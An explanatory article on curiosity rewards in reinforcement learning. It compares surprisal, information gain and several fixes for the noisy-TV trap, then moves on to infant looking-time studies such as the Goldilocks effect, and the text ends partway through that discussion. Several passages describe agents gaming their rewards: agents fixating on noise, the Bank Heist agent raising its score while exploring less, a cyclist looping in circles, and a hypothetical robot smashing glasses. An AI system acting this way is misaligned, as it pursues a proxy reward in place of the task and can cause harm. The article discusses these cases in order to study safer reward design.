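# What infant attention research suggests about safe curiosity rewards for AI

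## Curiosity rewards and measures of infant attention

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an artificial agent gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. A curiosity reward is one the agent earns for meeting something new, surprising or informative, whether or not that helps with its assigned task. A well-known weakness of these rewards is that an agent can often earn them from random noise, or from useless or dangerous behaviour. Developmental psychologists have studied how babies divide their visual attention, and some now describe infant looking with the same mathematics that engineers use to write curiosity rewards. This overlap raises the question of whether a reward modelled on infant attention would be more stable and safer than the usual kinds.

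### Why agents get a reward for curiosity

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less because designers multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1.

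This works when an untrained agent stumbles on rewards often enough to learn from them, but in many tasks rewards are too rare. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a maze that yields a reward only at the exit and a robot arm that must finish a long sequence of movements before it earns a reward. Until the first reward arrives, the agent has no evidence that one policy is better than another. The standard hard case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. Engineers could write a denser reward by hand, such as points for each step towards the maze's exit, but they would have to do it again for every new task.

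Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience or learning:

r = r_task + β × r_intrinsic

The coefficient β sets the weight of the curiosity reward relative to the task reward. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers typically fix β and tune it by hand, although its value can strongly affect what the agent learns.

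The older literature mostly uses two forms of intrinsic reward. With a prediction-error reward, the agent trains a model to predict its next observation and receives a reward equal to the prediction's error. A novelty bonus is higher for situations the agent has rarely or never encountered. In its simplest version, the agent receives 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation. Both rewards tend to be high where the agent has little experience, so they lead it to explore unfamiliar situations.

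Curiosity rewards can work very well. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded an agent for the errors of a network trained to copy the output of a second, randomly built network. These errors are larger on unfamiliar screens. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, while earlier methods that had neither human demonstrations nor access to the game's internal state had found about half. In a companion paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), much the same team rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments. The curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. The team's explanation is that game designers are good at placing new sights along the route to success, so seeking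 them out often raises the score. Such agents may therefore do less well outside games. Even in a few of the games, curiosity did not raise the score, and the curious agent did worse than chance.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to language models. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and added a bonus for responses to which the model assigned low probability. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, rose by about three points. The team capped the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward because the model might otherwise learn to write strange answers instead of correct ones.

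### Surprisal, information gain and learning progress

"New" and "surprising" are loose words, and the differences between the exact quantities behind them decide how a reward behaves.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer gave to an event before it happened. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, so an event given a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event given a probability of one quarter has a surprisal of 2 bits. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues define the curiosity reward as surprisal but compute it as squared prediction error, which is equivalent up to constants if the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width.

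Information gain measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. It is usually calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before the observation, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the new probability times log₂(new probability / old probability). Expected information gain is the average gain the observer can anticipate before looking. Learning progress is the fall in a learner's prediction error as it gains experience. Infant studies often use information gain to measure learning progress.

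A coin and a lamp illustrate how these quantities differ. Suppose a learner watches a fair coin and, separately, a lamp that is always on. It begins with a uniform prior, meaning it considers every possible bias equally likely. Its forecast for any outcome is (times seen + 1) / (observations so far + 2). Before the first observation, the forecast is 1/2 for both heands and "lamp on". After one observation, the forecast for the outcome it saw is 2/3. The information gain between those two forecasts is 2/3 × log₂(4/3) + 1/3 × log₂(2/3), or 0.277 − 0.195 = 0.082 bits.

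| Observation | Forecast before | Surprisal | Forecast after | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the coin or the lamp | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2/3 | 0.082 bits |
| Coin, toss 101, after 50 heads and 50 tails | 51/102 | 1 bit | 52/103 | 0.00007 bits |
| Lamp, look 101, still on | 101/102 | 0.014 bits | 102/103 | 0.0000007 bits |

After a hundred tosses, the learner has almost nothing left to learn about the coin, yet each toss still has a surprisal of 1 bit. An agent rewarded for surprisal would keep tossing it forever. The coin is a simple example of what researchers call a noisy TV, a source of endless unpredictable observations that holds a curious agent's attention and teaches it nothing. Information gain is now close to zero for both the coin and the lamp. Learning progress has vanished for both too, but only the lamp ever produced a lasting fall in error. Its surprisal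 fell from 1 bit on the first look to 0.58 on the second, 0.42 on the third and 0.014 by the hundred-and-first, while the coin's stayed around 1 bit throughout.

If the lamp goes out on look 101, the surprisal is 6.7 bits, far above anything else in the example. The information gain is only 0.005 bits, because one failure in 101 looks barely changes the forecast. The expected information gain of that look, averaged over both possible outcomes, was about 0.00005 bits.

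The figures depend on which beliefs the designer compares. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* (Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2023) compares successive forecasts, as the table does. If the designer instead compares the learner's whole distribution over the coin's possible biases before and after each toss, the first toss yields 0.28 bits and toss 101 yields 0.007, a hundred times the table's figure for that toss. Both measures shrink towards zero, but at quite different speeds. Information gain also does not measure accuracy. The first toss moved the learner from a correct forecast of 1/2 to an incorrect one of 2/3, but it still counts as a gain.

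Uncertainty is reducible, or epistemic, if more data can remove it, and irreducible, or aleatoric, if no amount of data can. The learner's doubt about the lamp was reducible, but the 1 bit of uncertainty that remains in each coin toss is not. A large prediction error does not show which kind an agent faces. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list four causes of error, of which only the first is a good reason to explore: too little data, real randomness, a model too limited to capture the pattern, and training that fails to find the best model available.

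The third cause shows that whether uncertainty is reducible depends partly on the learner. If the steady lamp is replaced by one that alternates between on and off, a learner that merely counts will keep forecasting "on" at about one half and find the lamp as surprising as the coin, though a learner that remembers the previous state would master it in a few looks. Reducibility also depends on where the learner can look. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a hidden bit and two places to observe. In one place the observations are coin flips unrelated to the bit, and in the other a single observation reveals it. A learner confined to the first place can collect data without end and never reduce its uncertainty about the second. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reaches the compatible conclusion that uncertainty can be split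 into reducible and irreducible parts only after specifying the learning method, the measure of loss and the policy for gathering data. A curious agent's own behaviour is that policy, so calling something "unlearnable" can only mean that this agent, with this model, cannot learn it from the places it can reach.

### How researchers measure infant attention

Infants cannot say what interests them, so psychologists record where they look and for how long. The basic measure of attention is looking time, the time before an infant looks away from a stimulus.

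The oldest procedure relies on habituation, the decline in looking as a stimulus repeats. An experimenter shows an infant the same picture for a set number of trials or until the infant meets a criterion. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the example of average looking time over the last three trials falling below half the average over the first three. The experimenter then shows a new picture, and renewed looking, or dishabituation, shows that the infant can tell the two apart. The method is good for testing what infants can discriminate but poor for finding out why they stop looking, since boredom, fatigue and completed learning could each explain the decline equally well.

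Newer studies use a camera system called an eye-tracker to follow infants' gaze while showing them sequences of events whose probabilities the experimenter controls. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) describes a typical procedure. Infants of seven and eight months sat on a parent's lap about 23 inches from the screen. The parent wore a visor and listened to music through headphones to avoid influencing the baby. A film of a laughing baby drew the infant's gaze to the centre of the screen. Objects then appeared from behind boxes, one event every two seconds, until the infant looked away for one continuous second or 60 seconds had passed.

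The look-away criterion is simple, but using it meant losing data. In the two experiments, 22.1 and 20.7 per cent of trials ended too early because the eye-tracker lost sight of the infant's eyes, usually when a head or an arm blocked the camera. Kidd and colleagues discarded those trials, along with any in which the infant saw fewer than four events. They also discarded the 2.4 and 5.4 per cent of trials in which the infant watched for the full minute, which removed a few of the sequences that held attention best. Because a look-away ends the trial, data on later events in a sequence come only from infants who were still watching. The team accounted for this with survival analysis, a statistical method from medical research that estimates the chance of an event at each moment among those who have not yet experienced it.

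In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, Poli, Serino and colleagues measured looking time at each stimulus and saccadic latency, the delay before the eyes jump to a target, as well as the look-away. In their task, a shape appears in the centre of the screen and then in one of four quadrants, with one quadrant more likely than the rest.

The ideal learner connects these recordings to curiosity rewards. It is a statistical model that is given the same events the infant sees and updates its probability estimates optimally, like the coin-and-lamp learner but with more outcomes. With four quadrants and a uniform prior, each quadrant begins at 25 per cent. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity in Early Childhood* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how one appearance in a quadrant raises its probability to 40 per cent and lowers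 the others to 20 per cent. The surprisal of that first appearance is 2 bits and the information gain is 0.078 bits. Researchers compute these values for every event and test which of them predicts whether the infant keeps looking. Before they had such models, they judged the complexity of a stimulus by eye or inferred it from the preferences they were trying to explain. Several studies using these models have linked infant attention to intermediate surprisal or to information gain.

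The ideal learner stands in for the infant's beliefs, which nobody can observe, so its estimates depend on its assumptions. A model that only counts events would misjudge an infant who had noticed a blinking pattern, so Kidd and colleagues also ran a version that predicts each event from the one before it. An engineer writes an agent's intrinsic reward into its code and can read its value at any step, but researchers have to infer an infant's reward from looking. Looking reflects some mixture of how strongly the stimulus attracts attention, memory and comparison with past stimuli, so a correlation between looking and information gain does not establish that the infant finds information rewarding.

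### Four tests of a safe curiosity reward

A curiosity reward is safe to the extent that it passes four tests.

1. The noise test: the reward fades when the agent faces randomness from which it can learn nothing.
2. The mastery test: the reward fades on whatever the agent already predicts well.
3. The knowledge test: the agent cannot raise the reward without gaining knowledge.
4. The conduct test: pursuing the reward neither causes harm nor displaces the task.

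Surprisal fails the noise test on the coin and comes close to passing the mastery test on the lamp. Information gain passes both. Suppose β is 0.1 in the formula for total reward, the discount factor is 0.99, and a maze has a reward of 1 at the exit and a coin by the entrance. An agent rewarded for surprisal collects 0.1 per toss, so an endless run of tosses is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, ten times as much as the exit. The designer would have to reduce β below 0.01 to make leaving the better choice, and a bonus that small may no longer get the agent to explore. The information gains from the same endless run add up, on average, to well under 1 bit, so the coin is worth less than 0.1 and leaving is the better choice. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) argues more generally that a bonus that persists can bias the trained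 policy away from the best solution to the task, so a good bonus should approach zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

Some curiosity rewards fail the knowledge test. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns the display off, or it can play with the display, which responds to button presses with random digits and colours under a rule the agent already knows. An agent that maximises discounted surprisal always skips the inspection. An agent with a count-based novelty bonus also skips it once the scoring period reaches 64 steps. An agent that maximises discounted information gain inspects the machine.

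Their second example shows that a reward can track belief and still favour learning less. There are 16 equally likely worlds, distinguished by four hidden bits, and the agent can learn either all four bits at once or only three of them, one at a time. If the reward is the total amount by which the agent's probabilities move, learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three bits separately earns 1 each, or 3 in total. If the reward is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the totals are 4 bits and 3 bits, and the agent prefers to learn everything. The two formulas both seem to reward "changing one's mind", but they favour opposite behaviour. These proofs assume a perfect maximiser, and a real agent in training may or may not find the behaviour that a reward favours. When a real agent does learn to exploit a flawed reward, the result is degenerate exploration, which is behaviour that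 keeps earning intrinsic reward without adding useful knowledge or reaching new situations.

The conduct test has two parts, and displacement of the task is the better documented. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) collects cases in which an added reward changed which policy was best. In one, a simulated cyclist earned reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. That bonus was unrelated to curiosity, but an intrinsic reward is added to the total reward in the same way and carries the same risk.

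Harm has to be assessed separately, because no measure of learning can be used to tell whether exploration is harmful. A household robot that drops every glass in the kitchen to see how each one breaks would pass the first three tests, since it would gain real knowledge and its reward would fade as its predictions improved.

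## How prediction-error and novelty rewards get stuck

Agents with either of the two older kinds of curiosity reward, the prediction-error reward and the novelty bonus, often stay near a source of noise and learn nothing from it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prediction-error reward in 1991. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakness soon appeared in environments with any randomness. Engineers have since devised several fixes, but each works only under certain conditions.

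### Computing a prediction-error reward

The computation has three steps. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each observation (typically a screen of pixels) into a shorter list of numbers called features. A second network, the forward model, takes the current observation and the agent's action and forecasts the features of the next observation. When that observation arrives, the agent receives the squared distance between the forecast and the actual features:

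r_intrinsic = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the action, f is the forward model and φ is the encoder. The forward model trains on everything the agent sees, so the reward shrinks in familiar places.

The encoder matters a great deal because it determines which prediction errors count. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues compared four encoders. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every game they compared, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, did fairly well but were somewhat unstable. The team therefore ran the full set of games with the other two encoders. One was a network with fixed random weights, which gives the forward model a fixed target. The other learned inverse dynamics features. It was trained to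 predict which action the agent took between two successive observations, so it has to encode whatever the agent's actions change and can ignore the rest.

Training is also unstable because the reward changes as the forward model learns. Burda and colleagues divided the reward by a running estimate of how much its discounted totals varied, to keep its scale steady. This makes training easier, but it may partly undo the fading that the mastery test requires, because dividing small errors by a small spread makes them large again.

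### Counting visits

A novelty bonus can be computed from visit counts alone, without a forecast. The version that gives 1/√n on the nth visit fades slowly, adding up to roughly 2√N over N visits to one situation. An agent that sees the same thing 10,000 times therefore receives about 200. If it spreads those visits evenly over four situations, it receives about 400, and if every observation is different, it receives 10,000. The agent gets more reward for variety even when it learns nothing from it. This explains why the count-based agent gives up the inspection in the alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues analysed. The live display produces four different labels, while nearly every observation after an inspection is the same. They also studied a related reward for spreading time evenly over states. In their three-state example, every policy that maximises this reward goes to a random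 state that reveals nothing and stays there.

Plain counts are also useless in a video game, where most screens appear at most once. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed using pseudo-counts instead. They train a model that assigns a probability to each observation, then measure how much that probability rises after the observation appears once more. If it barely rises, the observation gets a high pseudo-count, as if it had already appeared many times. A new screen that resembles familiar ones can therefore have a high pseudo-count on its first appearance. The method depends on the model capturing that resemblance, which is hard with static because two screens of it have little in common pixel by pixel.

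### The 2018 experiments

The 54 environments in the large-scale study were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a version of Pong in which curious agents controlled both paddles, and two three-dimensional mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received no points from the game. Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can score well in some games just by trying to stay alive. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they already predicted well, so they earned little reward there.

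Curious agents using inverse dynamics features beat random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and those using random features did so in 70 per cent. In *Super Mario Bros.* a curious agent discovered 11 levels. In *Pong* the two paddles kept up rallies for so long that the game software malfunctioned. Curious agents did worse than random play in some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. The team attributes such results either to scores that have little to do with exploration or to agents that explore inefficiently.

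Game score is a doubtful measure of exploration. In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes to rob banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze for another. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained an agent on prediction error alone, with inverse dynamics features. It learned to drive in and out of mazes endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the explosions or the banks' new positions. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared directly under the car, but the amount of maze it covered fell sharply. The figures of 70 and 75 per cent may therefore include some agents that were stuck in behaviour that happened to raise their score.

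Burda and colleagues did not notice such traps in their own games, so they built one. They started with a maze of nine rooms and a reward of 1 at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with an added prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently after long training.

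The television attracts the agent for the same reason as the coin. Even under a perfect forward model, the expected surprisal equals the entropy (average unpredictability) of the next observation. An agent that has learned everything about its environment will therefore still head for the place with the most entropy.

Later in 2018, a team that included some of the same researchers found the problem in an ordinary game. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues ran a prediction-error agent on Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", a standard setting that randomly repeats the agent's previous action. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. One accidental extra step at the boundary replaces the entire screen, so the prediction error there never goes away. The agent averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497.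 Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!. A small amount of randomness is enough to trap an agent if it greatly changes what the agent sees.

### Why the remote control defeats inverse dynamics features

Inverse dynamics features should keep an agent from getting stuck on a television that flickers by itself. The flicker doesn't help the network infer what the agent did, so the network can leave it out of the features, and then it won't make the features harder to predict.

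This changes when the agent has a remote control, because the change of picture is then the best evidence that it pressed the button, and the network needs to detect that change. The network encodes each observation separately and compares the results, so the features of each picture must contain enough detail to distinguish it from the others. The forward model then has to predict those details, which it cannot do because the agent's button press brings up a random picture. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) acknowledge this weakness in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*. Pathak had helped to devise the features two years earlier.

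Rewarding control directly does not help either. Empowerment is an intrinsic reward that measures how much the agent's actions influence a future observation. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximising it also chooses the live display over the inspection, because it can change a digit on the display by pressing buttons.

### Random network distillation and unfamiliar screens

Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation to avoid forecasting the future. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network trains to produce the same numbers from the same observation. The intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the two outputs. The method relies on neural networks making smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data.

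To check this, the team trained the predictor on images of handwritten digits. Most were zeros, which stood for places the agent had often visited, and the rest were of one other digit. The more images of that other digit the predictor trained on, the smaller its error on new ones.

The method removes two of the four causes of prediction error listed in the same paper. It removes randomness in the answer because the target network always produces the same output for the same observation. It removes the limits of the model because the designer can give the predictor the same structure as the target, so an exact copy is possible. Lack of data remains, as intended, and so does imperfect training, which the method relies on. A perfect training procedure might find the exact copy early, and the reward would then be zero everywhere, including in places the agent had never visited. The digit experiment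 suggests that ordinary training does not generalise that far.

The new method averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the prediction-error agent had averaged 400. But it removes randomness only from the target the predictor is trained to match, and a television can also make the predictor's input random. When the screen shows a picture the agent has never seen, the predictor has had no training on it, so its error is high and the agent is rewarded. With a handful of channels, the predictor eventually learns them all and the reward fades, but with a very large supply of pictures, the reward may not fade within any practical amount of training.

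Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the next game frame with photographs from a large image collection. Random network distillation and inverse dynamics features both did well without the photographs but badly with them. The team concluded that random network distillation remains vulnerable when the trap contains many new images.

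The method also has a weakness unrelated to noise. The last room on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the agent must leave two easier doors closed to save keys for the last two. Opening any door brings an immediate reward, and the bonus for saving the keys is too small and too delayed to outweigh that reward. The agent rarely solved the level, and it also tended to linger near deadly obstacles.

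### Rewarding disagreement between models

Pathak and colleagues train five forward models instead of one. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their five forecasts. The forecasts differ in unexplored places, where the models have had no relevant data, and the reward vanishes in familiar places because the models have all learned the same thing.

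Disagreement among the models falls for noise as it does for familiar observations, provided they have trained on enough of it. Suppose the next observation is a coin toss recorded as 0 or 1. The forecast that minimises squared error is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however long the agent watches. But the five models' forecasts all approach 0.5, and their expected disagreement is roughly 0.2 divided by the number of tosses, or about 0.02 after ten tosses and 0.0002 after a thousand.

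In the broadest recent test, *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) built seven curiosity rewards into the same agent, which learns a model of its environment and plans by imagining 15 steps ahead. Three of their tasks were puzzles in small grid worlds with doors and objects, each in a clean version and in a version where the agent's own actions triggered random distractions. In the noisy versions, plain disagreement kept working, but success fell to almost zero on all three puzzles with random network distillation, the prediction-error reward with inverse dynamics features, and a reward for visiting varied states. That last reward had been the best method on one of the clean puzzles.

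Disagreement did not give complete protection. Joseph and colleagues describe it as immune to the distraction by construction, yet the noise reduced how much of a maze the plain-disagreement agent explored with a simulated four-legged robot. Pathak and colleagues' argument applies only after enough samples. When random pictures are also inputs to the forward models, the models may need a great many of them before their predictions agree.

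Disagreement also scores each imagined step separately, so a plan can collect full reward at every step for visiting the same uncertain corridor junction. To address this, Joseph and colleagues subtract the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for. This raised the number of successes about tenfold in one puzzle without noise, and in the noisy robot maze the agent kept nearly all of its coverage. In a button-pressing puzzle with noise, however, the best final result came from a reward that multiplies disagreement by a measure of novelty within the episode. That reward had collapsed in all three noisy grid worlds, and the team has no clear explanation for the difference.

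The models can also agree and be wrong. Five models that only count outcomes would all forecast one half for the alternating lamp, so their disagreement would fall to zero and the agent would move on without learning the pattern. Training and running five models also takes more compute than training and running one, which matters more as models grow.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues took a cheaper route, with one network that produces two outputs for each pixel of the next observation. The first is a forecast of the pixel's value and the second is an estimate σ̂² of how much that value varies at random. The intrinsic reward is the average over all pixels of

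(actual value − forecast)² − η × σ̂²

where the weight η sets how much of the estimated noise to remove. The network learns σ̂² from its own errors. Its training loss divides each squared error by σ̂², so a high estimate makes a large error cheap, but the loss also contains a term that grows with the logarithm of σ̂², so the network cannot call everything noise without paying for it. For a pixel that is black or white at random, a well-trained network forecasts 0.5 and estimates a variance of 0.25. The squared error is also 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero.

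The team tested the method in grid worlds of four and six rooms, where one of the agent's actions filled about half of the next observation with random values. An ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the new agent was almost unaffected. In the two video games, the new method did better than all the others when photographs were present, but random network distillation and inverse dynamics features were still better without them. In Bank Heist, adding noise subtraction to the inverse dynamics agent made it cover more of the maze but score fewer points.

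The repair fails when the noise estimate is wrong. If the estimate is too low, the agent can still get stuck on noise, and if it is too high, the agent ignores something it could have learned. Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out that such estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar data, which is a serious limitation for an exploring agent because it spends much of its time in unfamiliar places.

The settings in these experiments lean towards subtracting too much for noise. In the video games η was 2, so a pixel of pure noise earns an average reward of minus its variance. This gives the agent a reason to avoid noisy places even if they contain something learnable. In the grid worlds η was 1, but the team multiplied the logarithmic term in the loss by 0.1, which makes the loss lowest when σ̂² is ten times the squared error. They also set negative rewards to zero. These choices worked in the tests,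 but the designer still has to tune the trade-off between ignoring noise and ignoring hard problems.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, estimate the noise differently. They measure the error that remains after the forward model has trained on an observation, and they train a separate network, the critic, to predict this remaining error for each place. The reward is the current error minus the critic's prediction. The critic's task is easier than the forward model's because it only has to learn how hard each place is to predict. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the mistake tends to correct itself, because the agent keeps returning there and collects the data that raise the estimate. The remaining error includes errors that the forward model is too limited to eliminate, so the agent also learns to stop seeking out what its own model cannot learn to predict well.

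Bhaskara and Wang compared the method with older rewards in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side, next to the boundary. The researchers ran each method five times and measured the forward model's average error on the learnable left half after 35,000 steps.

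| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level (for reference) | 1.74 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation on the screen | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that guessed a value midway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the prediction-error agent had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the grid by the end of the experiment. Random network distillation did almost as badly when its input was the screen, because 200 random pixels can form about 10^60 different patterns and practically every visit to the noisy half produced a new one. With the agent's position as its input, the same method did slightly better than random movement.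 Whether random network distillation gets stuck thus depends on its input, and a designer can't always supply a clean position.

The poor result for visit counts is harder to interpret. Visit counts reward noisy and learnable cells equally, which should waste about half of the agent's time. But random network distillation on the position has the same defect, and its error was less than half as large, so some of the poor result probably comes from how the agent learned from the counts. Random movement is also a strong baseline here, because the grid has no walls and a wandering agent soon drifts into the learnable half.

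The critic's agent spent 71 per cent of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 95 per cent for an agent that knew the true noise level. The critic clearly does better than older rewards in this grid, but noise is easy to estimate there because every noisy cell is equally noisy and no cell mixes noise with a pattern. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the critic in anything more complex. Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress, which requires no separate noise estimate.

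### Comparison with a goal-directed agent

Noise often distracts a curious agent without trapping it completely. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a four-room maze with the start and goal in opposite corners. It compared random network distillation with a method that has no curiosity reward. In that method, the agent receives a single goal and learns features of the places it visits, then heads for places whose features resemble the goal's. Places it visits without finding the goal gradually lose this resemblance, so the agent moves on to others.

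The team made one of the four rooms noisy by adding a third coordinate to the agent's observation, which took a new random value at every step in that room and was zero in the others. Agents using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-directed agents, and this continued after they had found the goal. They also visited 91 per cent of the combinations of position and random value, against 36 per cent for the goal-directed agents. Without the noise, they had covered slightly less than the goal-directed agents, at 82 against 90 per cent.

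The noise had a much smaller effect on task success. Random network distillation reached the goal in 90 per cent of attempts without noise, and its success rate fell by about 11 per cent with noise. The goal-directed method started from 98 per cent and fell by about 8 per cent. A single random number is a milder distraction than a screen of random pixels, because an agent can see most of the number's possible values within the 300,000 steps of training. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the curiosity reward may not account for the whole difference. The goal-directed method cannot replace curiosity in general. When the researchers gave a simplified version of it an unreachable goal, the agent explored the entire maze and then wandered at random.

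Some curiosity rewards seem able to cope with a noisy region. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) tested a reward based on features that capture which states tend to follow one another. The agent visited every cell in a 256 by 256 grid that contained a noisy region. The noise therefore did not trap the agent permanently, but full coverage doesn't show how much time it lost there.

Bastankhah and colleagues also tested a maze with no noise, in which agents could move freely along a third dimension that was irrelevant to reaching the goal. Agents using random network distillation explored about 65 per cent of this enlarged space, against 40 per cent for the goal-directed agents, a difference of roughly 330 cells. These extra cells were all predictable and new to the agents, so even a perfect noise filter would not have stopped the agents from exploring them.

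## Infant attention to events of intermediate complexity

A prediction-error reward rises as events become harder to predict, so agents that receive it get stuck on noise. Psychologists have long suspected that human curiosity peaks for events of intermediate predictability. If infants lose interest both in events that are too surprising and in events that are too predictable, a reward that is low at both extremes might keep an agent away from television static and blank walls.

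### Origins of the idea

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne set out an early version of this idea in his 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity*. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) summarises him as arguing that novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity create uncertainty, which raises arousal. In this account, people prefer a moderate level of arousal. They look for information that will reduce the uncertainty when arousal is too high, and for something more stimulating when it is too low.

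In *Infant Attention to Auditory Discrepancy* (1976), Dennis Kinney and Jerome Kagan habituated seven-and-a-half-month-old infants to a sound, then played them a sound that differed from it slightly, moderately, greatly or not at all. They measured attention by how much the infants' heart rates slowed. The response followed an inverted U and was strongest for moderate changes. They suggested that a preference for moderate novelty keeps infants from wasting time on what they already know and helps them complete partly formed ideas.

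"Moderate" was hard to define. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Moderate-discrepancy hypothesis* notes that the theory depends on what an infant already has in mind, which researchers did not know.

### The box experiments of 2012

Kidd and colleagues measured complexity as an ideal learner's surprisal. Their first experiment included 42 infants with an average age of 7.9 months. Each infant saw up to 42 displays of a patterned box that repeatedly opened and closed, with a familiar object such as a toy truck inside. The object was always there the first time the box opened. After that it appeared with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied between displays from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so some boxes were almost perfectly predictable and others were close to coin tosses. A display ended when the infant looked away for one second. The researchers shuffled the boxes, objects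 and probabilities for each infant so that an especially attractive toy could not produce the result.

The ideal learner forecasts each event from the number of times it has already occurred:

P(event i comes next) = (n_i + α) / (N + kα)

Here n_i is the number of times event i has occurred, N is the number of events so far and k is the number of possible events. The constant α sets how strongly the learner assumes at the outset that all events are equally likely. Kidd and colleagues set it to 1, and the shape of their result did not depend strongly on this choice. With one box there are two possible events, object or no object, and the rule is the same one that the coin-and-lamp learner used. If the object has appeared in all of the first four reveals, the forecast for a fifth appearance is 5/6, so another appearance has a surprisal of 0.26 bits and an empty box has 2.58. If it has appeared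 in four of the first ten, the forecast is 5/12 and its next appearance has a surprisal of 1.26 bits. (Kidd and colleagues averaged surprisal over all the probabilities that the model still allowed instead of using this single forecast, which gives somewhat higher values early in a sequence.)

Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising, and most likely to keep watching when its complexity was near 1.25 bits. Kidd and colleagues named this the Goldilocks effect.

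Kidd and colleagues tested for the U-shaped pattern with a regression that allowed for how long infants typically watch before looking away. They standardised complexity, squared it and estimated a coefficient for the squared value. A positive coefficient means that the chance of looking away rises on both sides of average complexity. In the first experiment the coefficient was 0.052, so infants were about 5 per cent more likely to look away for each standard deviation of squared complexity, which Kidd and colleagues call a relatively small effect. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. This is weak evidence on its own, especially because the regression treated repeated trials from the same infant as independent, which tends to make p-values too low.

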